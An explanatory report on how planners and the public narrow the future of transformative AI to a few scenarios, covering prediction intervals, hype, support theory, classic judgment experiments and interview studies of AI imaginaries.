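# How people narrow the future of transformative AI to a few scenarios

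## What it means to consider only a few futures

When people ask how artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world, they often answer with one of a few stories. They may say that AI will bring ruin, that it will bring plenty, or that the boom will fade. They may also choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress. Psychologists, forecasters and professional planners have studied how people narrow the future in this way, for AI and for other subjects, and some have developed methods for considering more possibilities.

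Suppose that in December 2026 a planner for a group of public hospitals has to forecast how AI will change hospital administration by 2032. The hospitals employ several thousand people who book appointments, code diagnoses and send out bills, and her forecast will determine how many more to train. She thinks of three scenarios. In the first, software takes over nearly all of this work. In the second, the AI boom collapses, the suppliers go bankrupt and the offices look much as they do today. In the third, software does a little more each year and the staff shrinks as people retire.

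None of the three specifies how large a change AI brings outside the hospitals. In 2016 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". It later reported that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it, in part because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" sounds so similar. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares the definition with three others and finds all four ambiguous; one of them requires only AI that goes beyond a narrow task and stops short of superintelligence. The paper uses electricity to show how demanding the original definition is. Electricity greatly changed daily life and communication, but on the paper's reading it did not by itself change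 the nature of civilisation as the agricultural revolution did, and it does not seem to have shifted measures of human well-being as sharply as the Industrial Revolution did. AI that replaced every hospital clerk would fall far short of transformative AI in the strict sense, which requires an effect on society comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

An imagined future is one that a person can describe, whether or not they think it likely, and an expected future is one that they do think likely. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) asked interviewees about the two separately in *Envisioning AI futures*. The planner can imagine a cyberattack that forces every hospital back to paper records without thinking it likely. She left that future out of her plan because she considered and rejected it. Other futures are missing because they never occurred to her, and more careful weighing of the futures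 she did think of would not add them.

### From a single number to a story

The planner makes her view precise by forecasting the share of today's administrative hours that software will do without a person in 2032. Her point forecast, the single number in the middle of the values she thinks possible, is 30%. Her 80% prediction interval, the range she expects to contain the true figure with 80% probability, is 15% to 50%. That leaves a 10% chance that the figure is lower and a 10% chance that it is higher. *The statistical forecasting perspective*, part of a textbook on forecasting, plots visitor numbers to Australia with both 80% and 95% intervals. The 95% interval is always wider, so comparing two people's intervals means little unless both used the same probability.

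A probability distribution spreads 100% of the probability over the possible values. Hers might put 10% on a share below 15%, 20% on 15% to 25%, 40% on 25% to 35%, 20% on 35% to 50%, and 10% on anything higher. A reader can work out the interval and a middle value from the distribution, but can't recover the distribution from the point forecast.

A scenario is a coherent account of one way events could unfold. For example, insurers might begin to accept bills that no person has checked in 2028. In 2029 a coding error costs two hospitals a great deal of money, and the health ministry then demands a human signature on large bills. By 2032 software does 30% of the hours. Unlike the 30% figure alone, this account includes causes and an order of events, but it has no probability attached and is not in itself a prediction. If each of the four steps has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened,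 the whole chain has a chance of about 24%, and every further detail lowers it. A scenario set is the group of scenarios that one report or exercise considers together. Its members need not be equally likely or cover every possibility, though readers easily mistake a set of three for a distribution with three outcomes.

### Three measures of narrowness

How narrow a person's view is can be measured by the number of distinct futures they list, the width of their prediction intervals, or the probability they reserve for outcomes that nobody has listed (the residual category). These measures can give conflicting results. The table gives invented answers from the planner and two colleagues.

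| | Futures listed | 80% interval for the share of hours | Residual category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 3 | 15% to 50% | 5% |
| Deputy | 9 | 27% to 33% | 3% |
| Finance director | 2 | 26% to 34% | 40% |

The planner lists few futures but gives a wide interval. Her deputy lists nine, which differ in who owns the software, how patients take to it and what the unions do, but in nearly all of them software ends up with about 30% of the hours. The finance director lists only two and gives a 40% probability to something else happening. That is hard to reconcile with his 80% interval, which runs from 26% to 34% of the hours. Even if the 20% probability outside the interval belongs entirely to futures he has not listed, at least half of the 40% must still fall inside it, so he is claiming to know a good deal about futures he cannot describe.

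Each measure has weaknesses. A count depends on which futures are treated as distinct. The planner could divide "the boom collapses" into a shortage of chips, a run of lawsuits and a loss of investors, and go from three futures to five without considering anything new. Dividing a broad possibility into named parts is called unpacking, and it usually raises the probability that people give to the whole. A count also ignores how far apart the futures are. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "half pipe of doom" for a debate that focuses on utopia and catastrophe and gives little attention to the large space between them. Those two futures span an enormous range, but the count is still two. Widths apply only to things that can be given a number. The residual category is missing from any questionnaire that doesn't offer "other" as an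 answer.

A narrow view is not necessarily mistaken. The deputy may know hospital software very well and have good reason for a six-point interval. Her calibration, the match between her stated probabilities and how often the events happen, would show whether she does. If she gives a hundred 80% intervals on different questions, about eighty should contain the outcome. If fifty do, her intervals are too narrow. Her forecast about 2032 is not enough to judge her calibration, even once the outcome is known.

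### What hype can be wrong about

Hype means public claims that promise more, or sooner, than the evidence at the time supports. Whether a claim is hype therefore doesn't depend on whether it later comes true. Claims about AI also tend to combine predictions about capability, diffusion and economic effect, which need to be checked separately. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested. Diffusion is the spread of a capability into use by firms and households. The economic effect is how that use changes output, costs, wages and jobs.

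Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinctions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and the researchers checked. In their example, a researcher forecasts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030, and an economist forecasts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be correct, because they are forecasting different things. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training and the same data still differ widely when they use the same definitions.

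*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), an economic model of rapid AI adoption, separates capability from diffusion with a formula. Capability grows exponentially. Of the tasks that AI could do, the share that firms have actually handed over by year *t* follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which in its standard form is

*d*(*t*) = *D* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*D* is the ceiling that adoption approaches in the long run, *k* sets how fast adoption rises, and *t*₀ is the year it rises fastest, when it is halfway to the ceiling. Firms lag behind the technology because they have to fit it into their existing systems, check its output and settle who is liable for mistakes.

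With invented figures for the hospitals (*D* = 0.8, *k* = 0.5, *t*₀ = 2033), the formula gives an adoption share of about 0.30 in 2032. If AI could do 90% of the administrative hours by then, it would be doing 27% of them. Raising the capability to 100% would increase that only to 30%, whereas keeping it at 90% and moving the midpoint of adoption two years earlier, to 2031, would increase it to 45%. With these numbers, the planner would do better to study how hospitals buy software than to follow the latest test results, though with a different curve the reverse could easily be true.

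Even saving 27% of the hours would not necessarily save 27% of the cost. Clerks may spend the saved time checking what the software wrote, and insurers may use their own software to contest more bills. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) argues more generally that a system can beat people in selected domains without a proportional economic benefit. The argument is conceptual, and economic data would be needed to measure how large the gap has been in practice.

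A single claim can therefore be both too bold and too cautious. Suppose a supplier announces in 2026 that by 2030 its software will code diagnoses as well as the best clerk, every hospital will use it, and administrative costs will halve. The software reaches that standard in 2027, but by 2030 only four hospitals in ten use it and costs are down by 6%. The supplier was three years too cautious about capability and far too confident about adoption and savings. An engineer citing the test results will say that people underestimated AI, while a finance director will say that it was oversold, and both will have evidence. A forecast can also overestimate capability and underestimate adoption, when hospitals rush to buy software that does not yet work well.

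### Why planners narrow the future, and when it does harm

Some narrowing is unavoidable. Ten yes-or-no questions about 2032 already yield 1,024 combinations, and no hospital group can write a plan for each. It also doesn't need to, because if two futures call for the same training programme, the planner can safely treat them as one for that decision. Leaving out a future causes problems when it would have called for a different decision and she has no time to change course after it arrives.

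Britain's pandemic planning is an unusually well-documented case. The 2019 national risk assessment contained two scenarios for human infectious disease: an influenza pandemic with 820,000 deaths, and an outbreak of another new infection with 200 deaths. It had no scenario for a pandemic of any disease other than influenza. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the Covid-19 public inquiry she chaired, Hallett (2024) concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had concentrated on coping with the effects of influenza and largely took its spread for granted, so they gave too little thought to testing, tracing and isolation. Officials had described their scenarios as "a scenario, not a prediction", but a review of the 2009 swine flu outbreak had already recorded unease that people might read such scenarios as predictions.

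Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency-planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, gave the inquiry the opposing argument, that nobody can reasonably plan for everything. She said the system relied on building capabilities and adapting them quickly, and her staff did not have the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. That is a good reason not to cover every scenario, but a weaker one for leaving out a coronavirus pandemic, which Hallett held was foreseeable because two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already caused outbreaks. The missing scenario is easier to pick out in hindsight, though. Hallett also accepted that influenza was and remains the greatest pandemic risk, and she counted reliance on a single scenario as one of five flaws, so it is unclear from this case how much of the damage came from narrowness alone. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About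 this module*, she recommends that governments assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk.

Sarma and colleagues want planners to treat AI forecasts much as defence planners treat possible wars, preparing for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding without first agreeing on how likely they are. They warn against basing plans on comfortable futures, and add that preparing for harder cases often helps in milder ones too. The British experience suggests a limit to this benefit. Britain prepared for a scenario with 820,000 deaths, but those preparations fitted badly when a different disease came, so scenarios need to be varied as well as severe.

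Even varied scenarios can't cover every future, so the size of the residual category also matters. Suppose an agreement to retrain staff at short notice would cost the hospitals 2 million, and lacking it would cost them 60 million in any future outside the planner's list. With 5% in her residual category, the expected loss is 3 million, so the agreement is worth buying. At her deputy's 3%, the expected loss is 1.8 million, which is less than the price of the agreement. The 60 million is a guess about futures nobody has described, so the calculation is rough. But it gives her a reason to spend something on general flexibility, which a plan built on only three stories would not.

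Some of the evidence on how people narrow the future comes from laboratory experiments, in which researchers count the possibilities people list and measure how much probability they leave for others. Interviews and published scenarios show which AI futures people can describe. Surveys record the expectations of experts and of superforecasters, people who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. Scored forecasts and economic data are the best check on hype. Other research covers remedies, chiefly scenario planning and backcasting. The standard procedure for scenario planning, intuitive logics, usually produces four scenarios on two axes. Backcasting starts from a described future and works back to the steps that would lead to it. Experimenters have tested whether some of these methods widen people's judgement.

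## Laboratory experiments on how people list and weigh possibilities

The hospital planner reserved 5% for futures she had not listed. Whether that is enough depends on how well people can sense what a list leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports an early test of this, using cars that would not start. The researchers used a type of diagram in which engineers sort everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. They removed some branches and measured how much people raised their estimate for "all other problems".

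### Missing branches

The full diagram had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. College students estimated how many of every 100 failed starts came from each branch. One group saw the full diagram, and two others saw versions missing three of the named branches. The instructions said that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

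Students who saw the full diagram put a combined 39% of failures in the starting, ignition and mischief branches and 7.8% in "all other problems". Students who noticed that those three branches were missing from their diagram should have moved the 39% into "all other problems", bringing it to about 46.8%. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the students' averages and those of professional mechanics who did the same task.

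| Who judged, and what was missing | "Other", full diagram | "Other", shortened diagram | "Other" if fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. In the first student group, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged starting failures of any kind less likely, so an incomplete list of causes can make an event seem rarer.

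Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, as almost as insensitive to omissions from the diagram as the students. Yet the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with about 16% for students with the same diagram, so they may have been more sensitive than this description suggests. There were only 29 mechanics, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people with more knowledge of the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

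One objection is that the instructions also called the named branches "major" causes, so a student who knew little about cars could reasonably conclude that anything left out was minor. The objection is weaker for the mechanics, because those who saw the full diagram attributed a quarter of all failures to the ignition system.

The number of branches mattered more than the detail within them. People gave similar answers whether a branch had a long list of faults beneath it or only a heading. But when the experimenters split one branch into two, people attributed about 30% more failures to the same faults. By analogy, the planner might correct more by adding a heading for a future she had left out than by describing the existing three in more detail.

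Her position differs from that of the students, who judged someone else's list in one short task and lost nothing by being wrong. Most other experiments on this subject have similar limits. Many used students, and few concerned AI. These experiments are good evidence that a mechanism exists, but much weaker evidence about how strongly it affects a hospital group that spends months on a forecast.

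### What comes to mind first

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that it can mislead people even about ordinary words. They gave students 60 seconds to list seven-letter words. Students asked for words ending in "ing" listed 6.4 on average, while those asked for words with "n" in the sixth position listed 2.9, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in the sixth position. Other students estimated how many words of each type would appear in four pages of a novel, and their median answers were 13.4 for "ing" words and 4.7 for words with "n" in the sixth position.

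A similar error appears in judgments of risk. In experiments that Slovic and colleagues review, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, estimated how many people die each year from 41 causes. They knew roughly which causes were common and which were rare. But they thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, which actually kill about 15 times as many. They also wrongly thought homicide killed more people than stomach cancer. Their estimates were skewed in similar ways to the coverage in two newspapers, which ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on deaths from disease. This doesn't establish that the coverage caused the errors, since editors may also print what readers already worry about.

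Dramatic AI futures probably have the same advantage. Someone who has read several accounts of an AI catastrophe, and none of hospitals buying software that nobody uses, will recall the catastrophe more easily, whatever its probability. Experience can also limit what people imagine. The geographer Robert Kates, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, found in 1962 that flood-plain managers treated the largest recent flood as roughly the worst that could happen.

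### Imagining an outcome and adding detail to it

Just imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had previously been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game.

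Earlier researchers had asked people to explain a hypothetical event, and thought that explaining it made it seem more likely by supplying causes. Carroll therefore had some students explain the outcome as well as imagine it. Their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it, so imagining the outcome was enough to make it seem more likely. But students who imagined a good football season did not predict a better win-loss record. Reading a story about AI may likewise change which outcome a person expects without much changing their numerical forecasts, but a single null result is weak evidence for this.

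In a 1991 review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, the psychologist Derek Koehler offered a broader account. To explain or imagine an outcome, a person has to temporarily treat it as true. While doing so, they interpret the evidence in its favour, and afterwards they find it harder to take the alternatives seriously. On this account, the planner's work on her first scenario affects how she judges the other two, and a future she never works through does not become more believable in this way.

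Detail creates a further problem. The planner's four-step scenario became less probable with every step, and the conjunction rule puts this in general form:

*P*(A and B) ≤ *P*(B)

Tversky and Kahneman used a sketch of a fictional woman called Linda to test how people judge probability. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. People ranked eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement." The second cannot be more probable than the first. A companion problem described Bill, a dull man who was good at mathematics, and asked whether he was more likely to play jazz or to be an accountant who plays jazz.

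The researchers gave these problems to undergraduates with no training in statistics, graduate students who had taken at least one statistics course, and doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced ones. Some saw the combined statement beside its parts, while others saw only the combined statement or only the parts. The combined statement received the higher average rank in all 12 comparisons across the two problems. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judged how well each statement fitted the person. When 88 other students ranked the statements by resemblance alone, 85% said that Linda resembled a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. The researchers also found the error in medical forecasts, sports forecasts and scenarios of political events.

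Researchers have disputed the interpretation of these rankings more than the rankings themselves. Gerd Gigerenzer and other critics argued that "probable" has several meanings in ordinary speech, and that many people give the right answer when asked how many out of 100 such women would fit each description. In Tversky and Kahneman's own results, people also separated what is typical from what is common when the wording helped them. In one group, 68% said that weighing between 124 and 125 pounds was more typical of a female Stanford student than weighing more than 135 pounds, but 78% of another group said that more of these students were in the heavier range.

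Extra detail can make a scenario sound better informed while making it less likely. For example, "Software does most of the administrative hours by 2032" sounds bare next to "Insurers start accepting unchecked bills in 2028, rival hospitals follow, and software does most of the administrative hours by 2032." A planner can compare the two by asking in how many of 100 possible versions of 2032 each would be true. Every version that fits the longer statement also fits the shorter one.

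### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler later built a general theory from findings like these. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, attach judged probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a support value, *s*, which represents how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than B is

*P*(A rather than B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

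Swapping A and B turns the top line into *s*(B), so the two answers add up to 100%. The theory also makes a psychological assumption that does not follow from the formula. If A is a broad description, and A₁ to Aₙ are separate parts that together cover the same ground, then

*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂) + … + *s*(Aₙ)

People thus give a possibility no more support when it is named as a whole than when its parts are listed, and they usually give it less. Listing the parts reminds people of some they had overlooked and draws their attention to others they had considered only briefly.

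Suppose the planner judges "AI progress stalls by 2032" to be 20% likely, as she would if its support were 20 and the support for "AI progress continues" were 80. A colleague then asks her separately how likely progress is to stall mainly because of a chip shortage, a loss of investment, a technical dead end or lawsuits. She says 12%, 10%, 8% and 6%, which add up to 36%. A stall can have only one main cause, so these possibilities do not overlap. Her answers are therefore inconsistent, because a stall should be at least 36% likely. Without the word "mainly", they might be consistent, because two causes could operate together and the sum would count some futures twice.

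Her answer also depends on how the question describes the alternative. Suppose the four causes keep their support values of 12, 10, 8 and 6, and "progress continues" has support of 80 as a single phrase but 120 when the question divides it into slow, moderate and rapid progress.

| Description of a stall | Description of continued progress | Judged probability of a stall |
|---|---|---|
| One phrase (20) | One phrase (80) | 20% |
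| Four causes (36) | One phrase (80) | 31% |
| One phrase (20) | Three speeds (120) | 14% |
| Four causes (36) | Three speeds (120) | 23% |

Her evidence is the same in every row. If a survey offers three speeds of progress and one box for a stall, respondents could give a stall less than half the probability they would give it if the survey listed four causes of a stall and one box for progress.

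Detailed stories take probability from unlisted futures in the same way. Suppose the planner's story of a software takeover has support of 30, and she compares it with "something else", which also has 30. She will judge the takeover 50% likely. If naming the alternatives raised their combined support to 90, she would judge the same story 25% likely. Unnamed futures add too little to the formula's denominator, so the story's probability comes out too high.

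*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports experiments in which doctors gave possibilities less probability when fewer of them were listed separately, even though the possibilities were the same. In one, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half assigned probabilities to two diagnoses and "none of the above". The other half had the same list with three more diagnoses added. The first group gave 50% to everything beyond the original two diagnoses, while the second gave 69% to the same possibilities. Doctors gave gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, a probability of 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

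In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv considered the case of a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged how likely one of four outcomes was, and the four together covered every possibility.

| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
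| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

The four averages add up to 164%. In a group of 149 medical students, half judged the chance that the same man would survive his hospital stay and half judged the chance that he would die. Their averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. That total fits the formula for two alternatives and counts against the simpler explanation that people inflate the probability of whatever they are asked about.

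People may assume that a possibility is fairly likely if a researcher asks about it. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute to the effect, but they had told the physicians in Tel Aviv that colleagues were judging other outcomes, and the total was still far above 100%. The effect also influenced decisions. The researchers described a woman with fever and a headache to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned sinusitis as one possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it listed four more serious possibilities as well, 32% did.

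Auditors show a still larger effect. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced staff at large international accounting firms judged events at a client company, and splitting one hypothesis into four that together meant the same thing more than doubled its judged likelihood. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, however, reported results that contradict support theory's prediction about unpacking. They varied how typical the named examples were to test the idea that people understand a category through its typical members. If they do, naming a typical cause should add little, because people already had it in mind. For example, adding "investors lose patience" to a question about a stall might change almost nothing.

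The larger number is not necessarily more accurate. The physicians in Tel Aviv overestimated every outcome compared with frequencies in the medical literature. If the planner moved from 20% to 36%, she would remove an inconsistency, but 20% might be the better estimate, because her figures for the four causes could each be too high. She would do better to divide every future on her list into similarly detailed parts and then adjust the probabilities to total 100%.

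### Intervals that are too narrow

People also leave out possibilities when they forecast a number. Slovic and colleagues report that, in experiments with many kinds of people and questions, 20% to 50% of true values fell outside people's 98% intervals, when only about 2% should have.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to anchoring, in which people start from a number and do not move far enough from it. That number can come from almost anywhere. In another version of the study on causes of death, the researchers first told people either that about 50,000 Americans a year died in motor accidents or that about 1,000 died from electrocution. Both figures were accurate, but the two groups' estimates for some causes differed by as much as a factor of five. A planner who starts from the share of hours that software does today, say 5%, may reach a different upper bound from one who starts from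 a supplier's promise of 90%.

Expertise does not reliably prevent people from giving ranges that are too narrow. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed, and each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, all seven ranges would have missed less than 1% of the time. But they were all judging the same embankment, so one unusual feature of the clay could have misled them all.

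Training helped somewhat in a related task. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which 66 people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. Another 40 people did the same task after a 20-minute lecture on probability, odds and calibration. At 100 to 1, they were right 81% of the time, still well short of the 99% that such odds imply. Most participants in similar studies were willing to bet on their odds, which suggests they meant them.

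The choice of questions may exaggerate this overconfidence. Nearly a third of the first group gave odds above 50 to 1 that homicide is more common than suicide, which is false, and memory misleads many people in the same direction. A test with many such pairs will make people look more overconfident than everyday questions would. Gigerenzer and others later developed this objection. However, the question about the embankment was not a trick question, and most questions about AI aren't either.

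### Growth that doubles

Forecasts of AI often involve quantities that have been doubling, and people are bad at extending such series. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed people exponentially growing series, as numbers or graphs, and asked them to continue the series by intuition. Their estimates were far too low, and it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Neither instructions about exponential growth nor daily experience with growing quantities improved the estimates. Later researchers found similar errors in judgments of compound interest and of the spread of Covid-19.

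Suppose the longest clerical job that software could finish alone in 2025 would take a person half an hour, and in 2026 the longest would take an hour. If the length keeps doubling every year, it will be 2⁶ = 64 hours in 2032. A planner who instead adds half an hour each year will expect 4 hours, which is too low by a factor of 16, and even an interval of 3 to 6 hours around that forecast would be far too low. Someone who is sure that the growth is exponential still needs a very wide interval, because doubling every 18 months leads to 16 hours in 2032, while doubling every eight months leads to 512.

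In the laboratory there is a correct answer because the experimenter has decided that the series continues. AI's growth may not continue at the same rate, since a shortage of chips, data or money could slow it, and a person who guesses low may be allowing for that. Plotting the numbers on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line, removes much of the arithmetical error but makes it tempting to extend the line without asking what could bend it. A planner needs one estimate that assumes the doubling continues and another that assumes it slows. Both are estimates of capability, so she still has to allow for slow adoption.

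## Interviews and surveys on the AI futures people can imagine

Researchers have mostly used interviews to find out which futures people can describe for AI. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, half between October 2021 and April 2022 and half between October 2024 and February 2025. None studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and none worked in IT. The students described a very bad and a very good long-term future involving robots and AI, however unlikely those futures were. In a separate part of the interview, they said what they actually expected.

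### Vivid disasters and vague improvements

Students readily described bad futures, including robot uprisings, machine dictatorships, and people with nothing useful left to do. Many named a film, and for many of them the first image was from *Terminator*. One answered only, "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used a film as shorthand for a bad future, trusting the interviewer to know the plot.

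The students' good futures were mostly brief and abstract, though a few students described one in detail. Healthcare and education would improve, and robots would cook, clean and wash the dishes. The most common theme was an easier life. Vicsek and Pinter found only a few references to hopeful films in all 60 interviews, but some students borrowed from the cheerful opening scenes that films show before the trouble starts. More than half said that the bad future was easier to talk about. Fewer said the good future was easier, and Vicsek and Pinter suspect that some of them were expressing a hope.

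People can picture and elaborate bad futures with AI much more easily than good ones, a difference Vicsek and Pinter call the AI futures imagination gap and attribute to the greater supply of stories about disaster. The disasters the students imagined overturned society and were usually 100 to 200 years away, while their good futures resembled today's homes with better appliances. Most of the students could describe very little of the utopia at one end of Avin's "half pipe of doom."

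A shortage of hopeful stories is a plausible cause, and one student pointed out that a world in which everyone is satisfied offers little drama. But people may also find it easier to describe one thing going wrong than a whole society going right, whatever films they have seen. The questions may also have contributed, because the interviewers mentioned robots together with AI and asked about the next 50 to 100 years, both of which invite science fiction. A question about hospital billing in 2032 would give people less reason to mention *Terminator*. And because the interviewers asked for one good future and one bad one, the study can't show how many futures the students would have listed unprompted.

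The study also can't show how common the gap is in Hungary, let alone elsewhere, because it covered sixty students in one city. Vicsek and Pinter note that young adults have probably seen more dystopian fiction than older people, and that young, educated people may fear AI less. They think the pattern could extend further, because the students referred to Western films that people know in many countries. Their proposed remedies include more hopeful stories and backcasting, which means working backward from a desirable future.

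### Films as templates and as shorthand

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight mentioned it. Some had picked up the plots from jokes and conversation. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

But few of the students took the films as forecasts. Two thought science fiction highly realistic and six thought it entirely unrealistic, while most of the others said it exaggerated real problems. A student who dismissed the idea of a machine dictatorship could still worry about people becoming too dependent on machines. Fiction therefore affected expectations indirectly, by suggesting problems that students then scaled down or postponed. A few students instead found the films too gloomy and became more hopeful about AI. Students more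 commonly saw the modest good future, in which machines make daily life easier, as achievable.

This fits a rival account of why people mention films. Hughes and Kitzinger (2008), whose work Vicsek and Pinter discuss, studied British focus groups on new technologies and found that people used fiction mostly as a metaphor or an illustration. Kitzinger later argued that many people interpret science fiction in a sophisticated way and know that it is fiction. On this account, people use "Terminator" as shorthand for "a machine that we can't switch off", and the reference reveals little about what they expect to happen.

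The Budapest interviews support this account on the question of belief. They fit less well with the idea that films are only shorthand, because people who already had their own ideas about the future should have been able to describe a good one even with no film to name. Vicsek and Pinter argue that films also provide plots, turning points and characters. But a student who answers with a film title hasn't shown that she could supply the plot herself, so some of the bad futures may have been less developed than they seemed. Researchers could test this by asking people to describe a good future and a bad one without naming any film, then comparing how detailed the descriptions are.

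People who build AI also described extreme futures that they did not expect. *Spectrum of AI futures imaginaries by AI practitioners in Finland and Singapore* (Hautala and Heino, 2023) reports interviews with 35 AI and robotics practitioners between autumn 2018 and summer 2019. The practitioners described the best, worst and likely futures, and the researchers grouped their answers into three ranges.

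| Best future | Worst future | Likely future |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists people, who have time for meaningful lives | AI controls or destroys humanity | Close to the best |
| People and AI innovate together in a democratic, sustainable society | Inequality grows, and people fear their dependence on technology | In between |
| The economy is sustainable and power is dispersed | Corporations own the data and control AI's development | Close to the worst |

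The practitioners with the most extreme worst case were the most hopeful about what would happen. Hautala and Heino suggest that the extreme image may explain the hope, presumably because any other future looks good compared with extinction. This is speculative, given so few interviews. It could equally be that a *Matrix*-like world seemed remote to the practitioners, whereas they already dealt with corporate power. Many worked in small companies or universities and felt powerless against firms that held far more data.

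In Carroll's experiments, by contrast, imagining an outcome made people think it more likely. The interviews do not refute this, because everyone described both a good and a bad future, which leaves no comparison group. The students might have expected even less trouble if nobody had asked them to picture a disaster. But the interviews show that people can describe a future vividly and still think it unlikely. Counting mentions of killer robots would therefore exaggerate how many people expect them.

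### The speed that few imagined

Hautala and Heino's practitioners generally believed that AI would become as intelligent as people, but their estimates of how long this would take ranged from 15 to 300 years. *Integrating futures imaginaries, expectations and anticipatory practices* (Hautala and Ahlqvist, 2022) reports the same range from interviews with 26 practitioners, all but one of whom expected AI to reach that level. These 26 match most of Hautala and Heino's larger group exactly in country and type of job, so they are almost certainly the same people, and the two papers amount to one piece of evidence.

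Looking back in 2023, Hautala and Heino concluded that the practitioners had not anticipated how quickly AI would advance or how quickly tools such as ChatGPT would enter everyday life. The practitioners' estimates for human-level AI don't establish this on their own, since even the earliest was about 2034, but ChatGPT appeared less than four years after the interviews. Hautala and Heino give two possible reasons. The practitioners worked far from the leading companies and had little access to their data, and people tend to judge AI's progress by comparing it with human intelligence. People waiting for AI that matches humans at everything may give little thought to less general systems, such as one that writes passable essays.

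Many of the practitioners also expected AI to take over repetitive work and leave people free to be creative, although a few thought that machines could be creative too. The first group of Budapest students often similarly assumed that AI would not produce genuine art in the foreseeable future. By the second round of interviews, this assumption had largely disappeared, and some students worried that AI was already moving into the arts. Many practitioners and students had failed to consider that AI might do creative work, even though the practitioners knew far more about the technology.

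The second group of students had often used ChatGPT or an image generator. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some thought that using AI showed how much the films exaggerated, while others found the films more believable now that a machine could converse fluently. The two rounds involved different students, and news coverage of AI also changed in between, so direct experience may not explain the whole difference. The imagination gap remained even among students who had used AI, and when they imagined a good future with the tools they knew, it often looked much like the present.

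A larger American survey found little change over part of the same period. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) analysed answers from 1,232 people in late 2021 and 1,169 in spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Respondents imagined a world in which sentient AI (AI that can have experiences such as happiness and suffering) had become widespread, then answered six questions about it on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much").

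| Forecast about a world with widespread sentient AI | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People use AI as a subject in scientific and medical research | 3.43 |
| People exploit AI for its labour | 3.25 |
| It is important to reduce the share of AI systems that are unhappy | 3.05 |
| AI welfare is an important social issue | 2.94 |
| Advocacy for AI rights is necessary | 2.93 |
| People treat AI cruelly | 2.79 |

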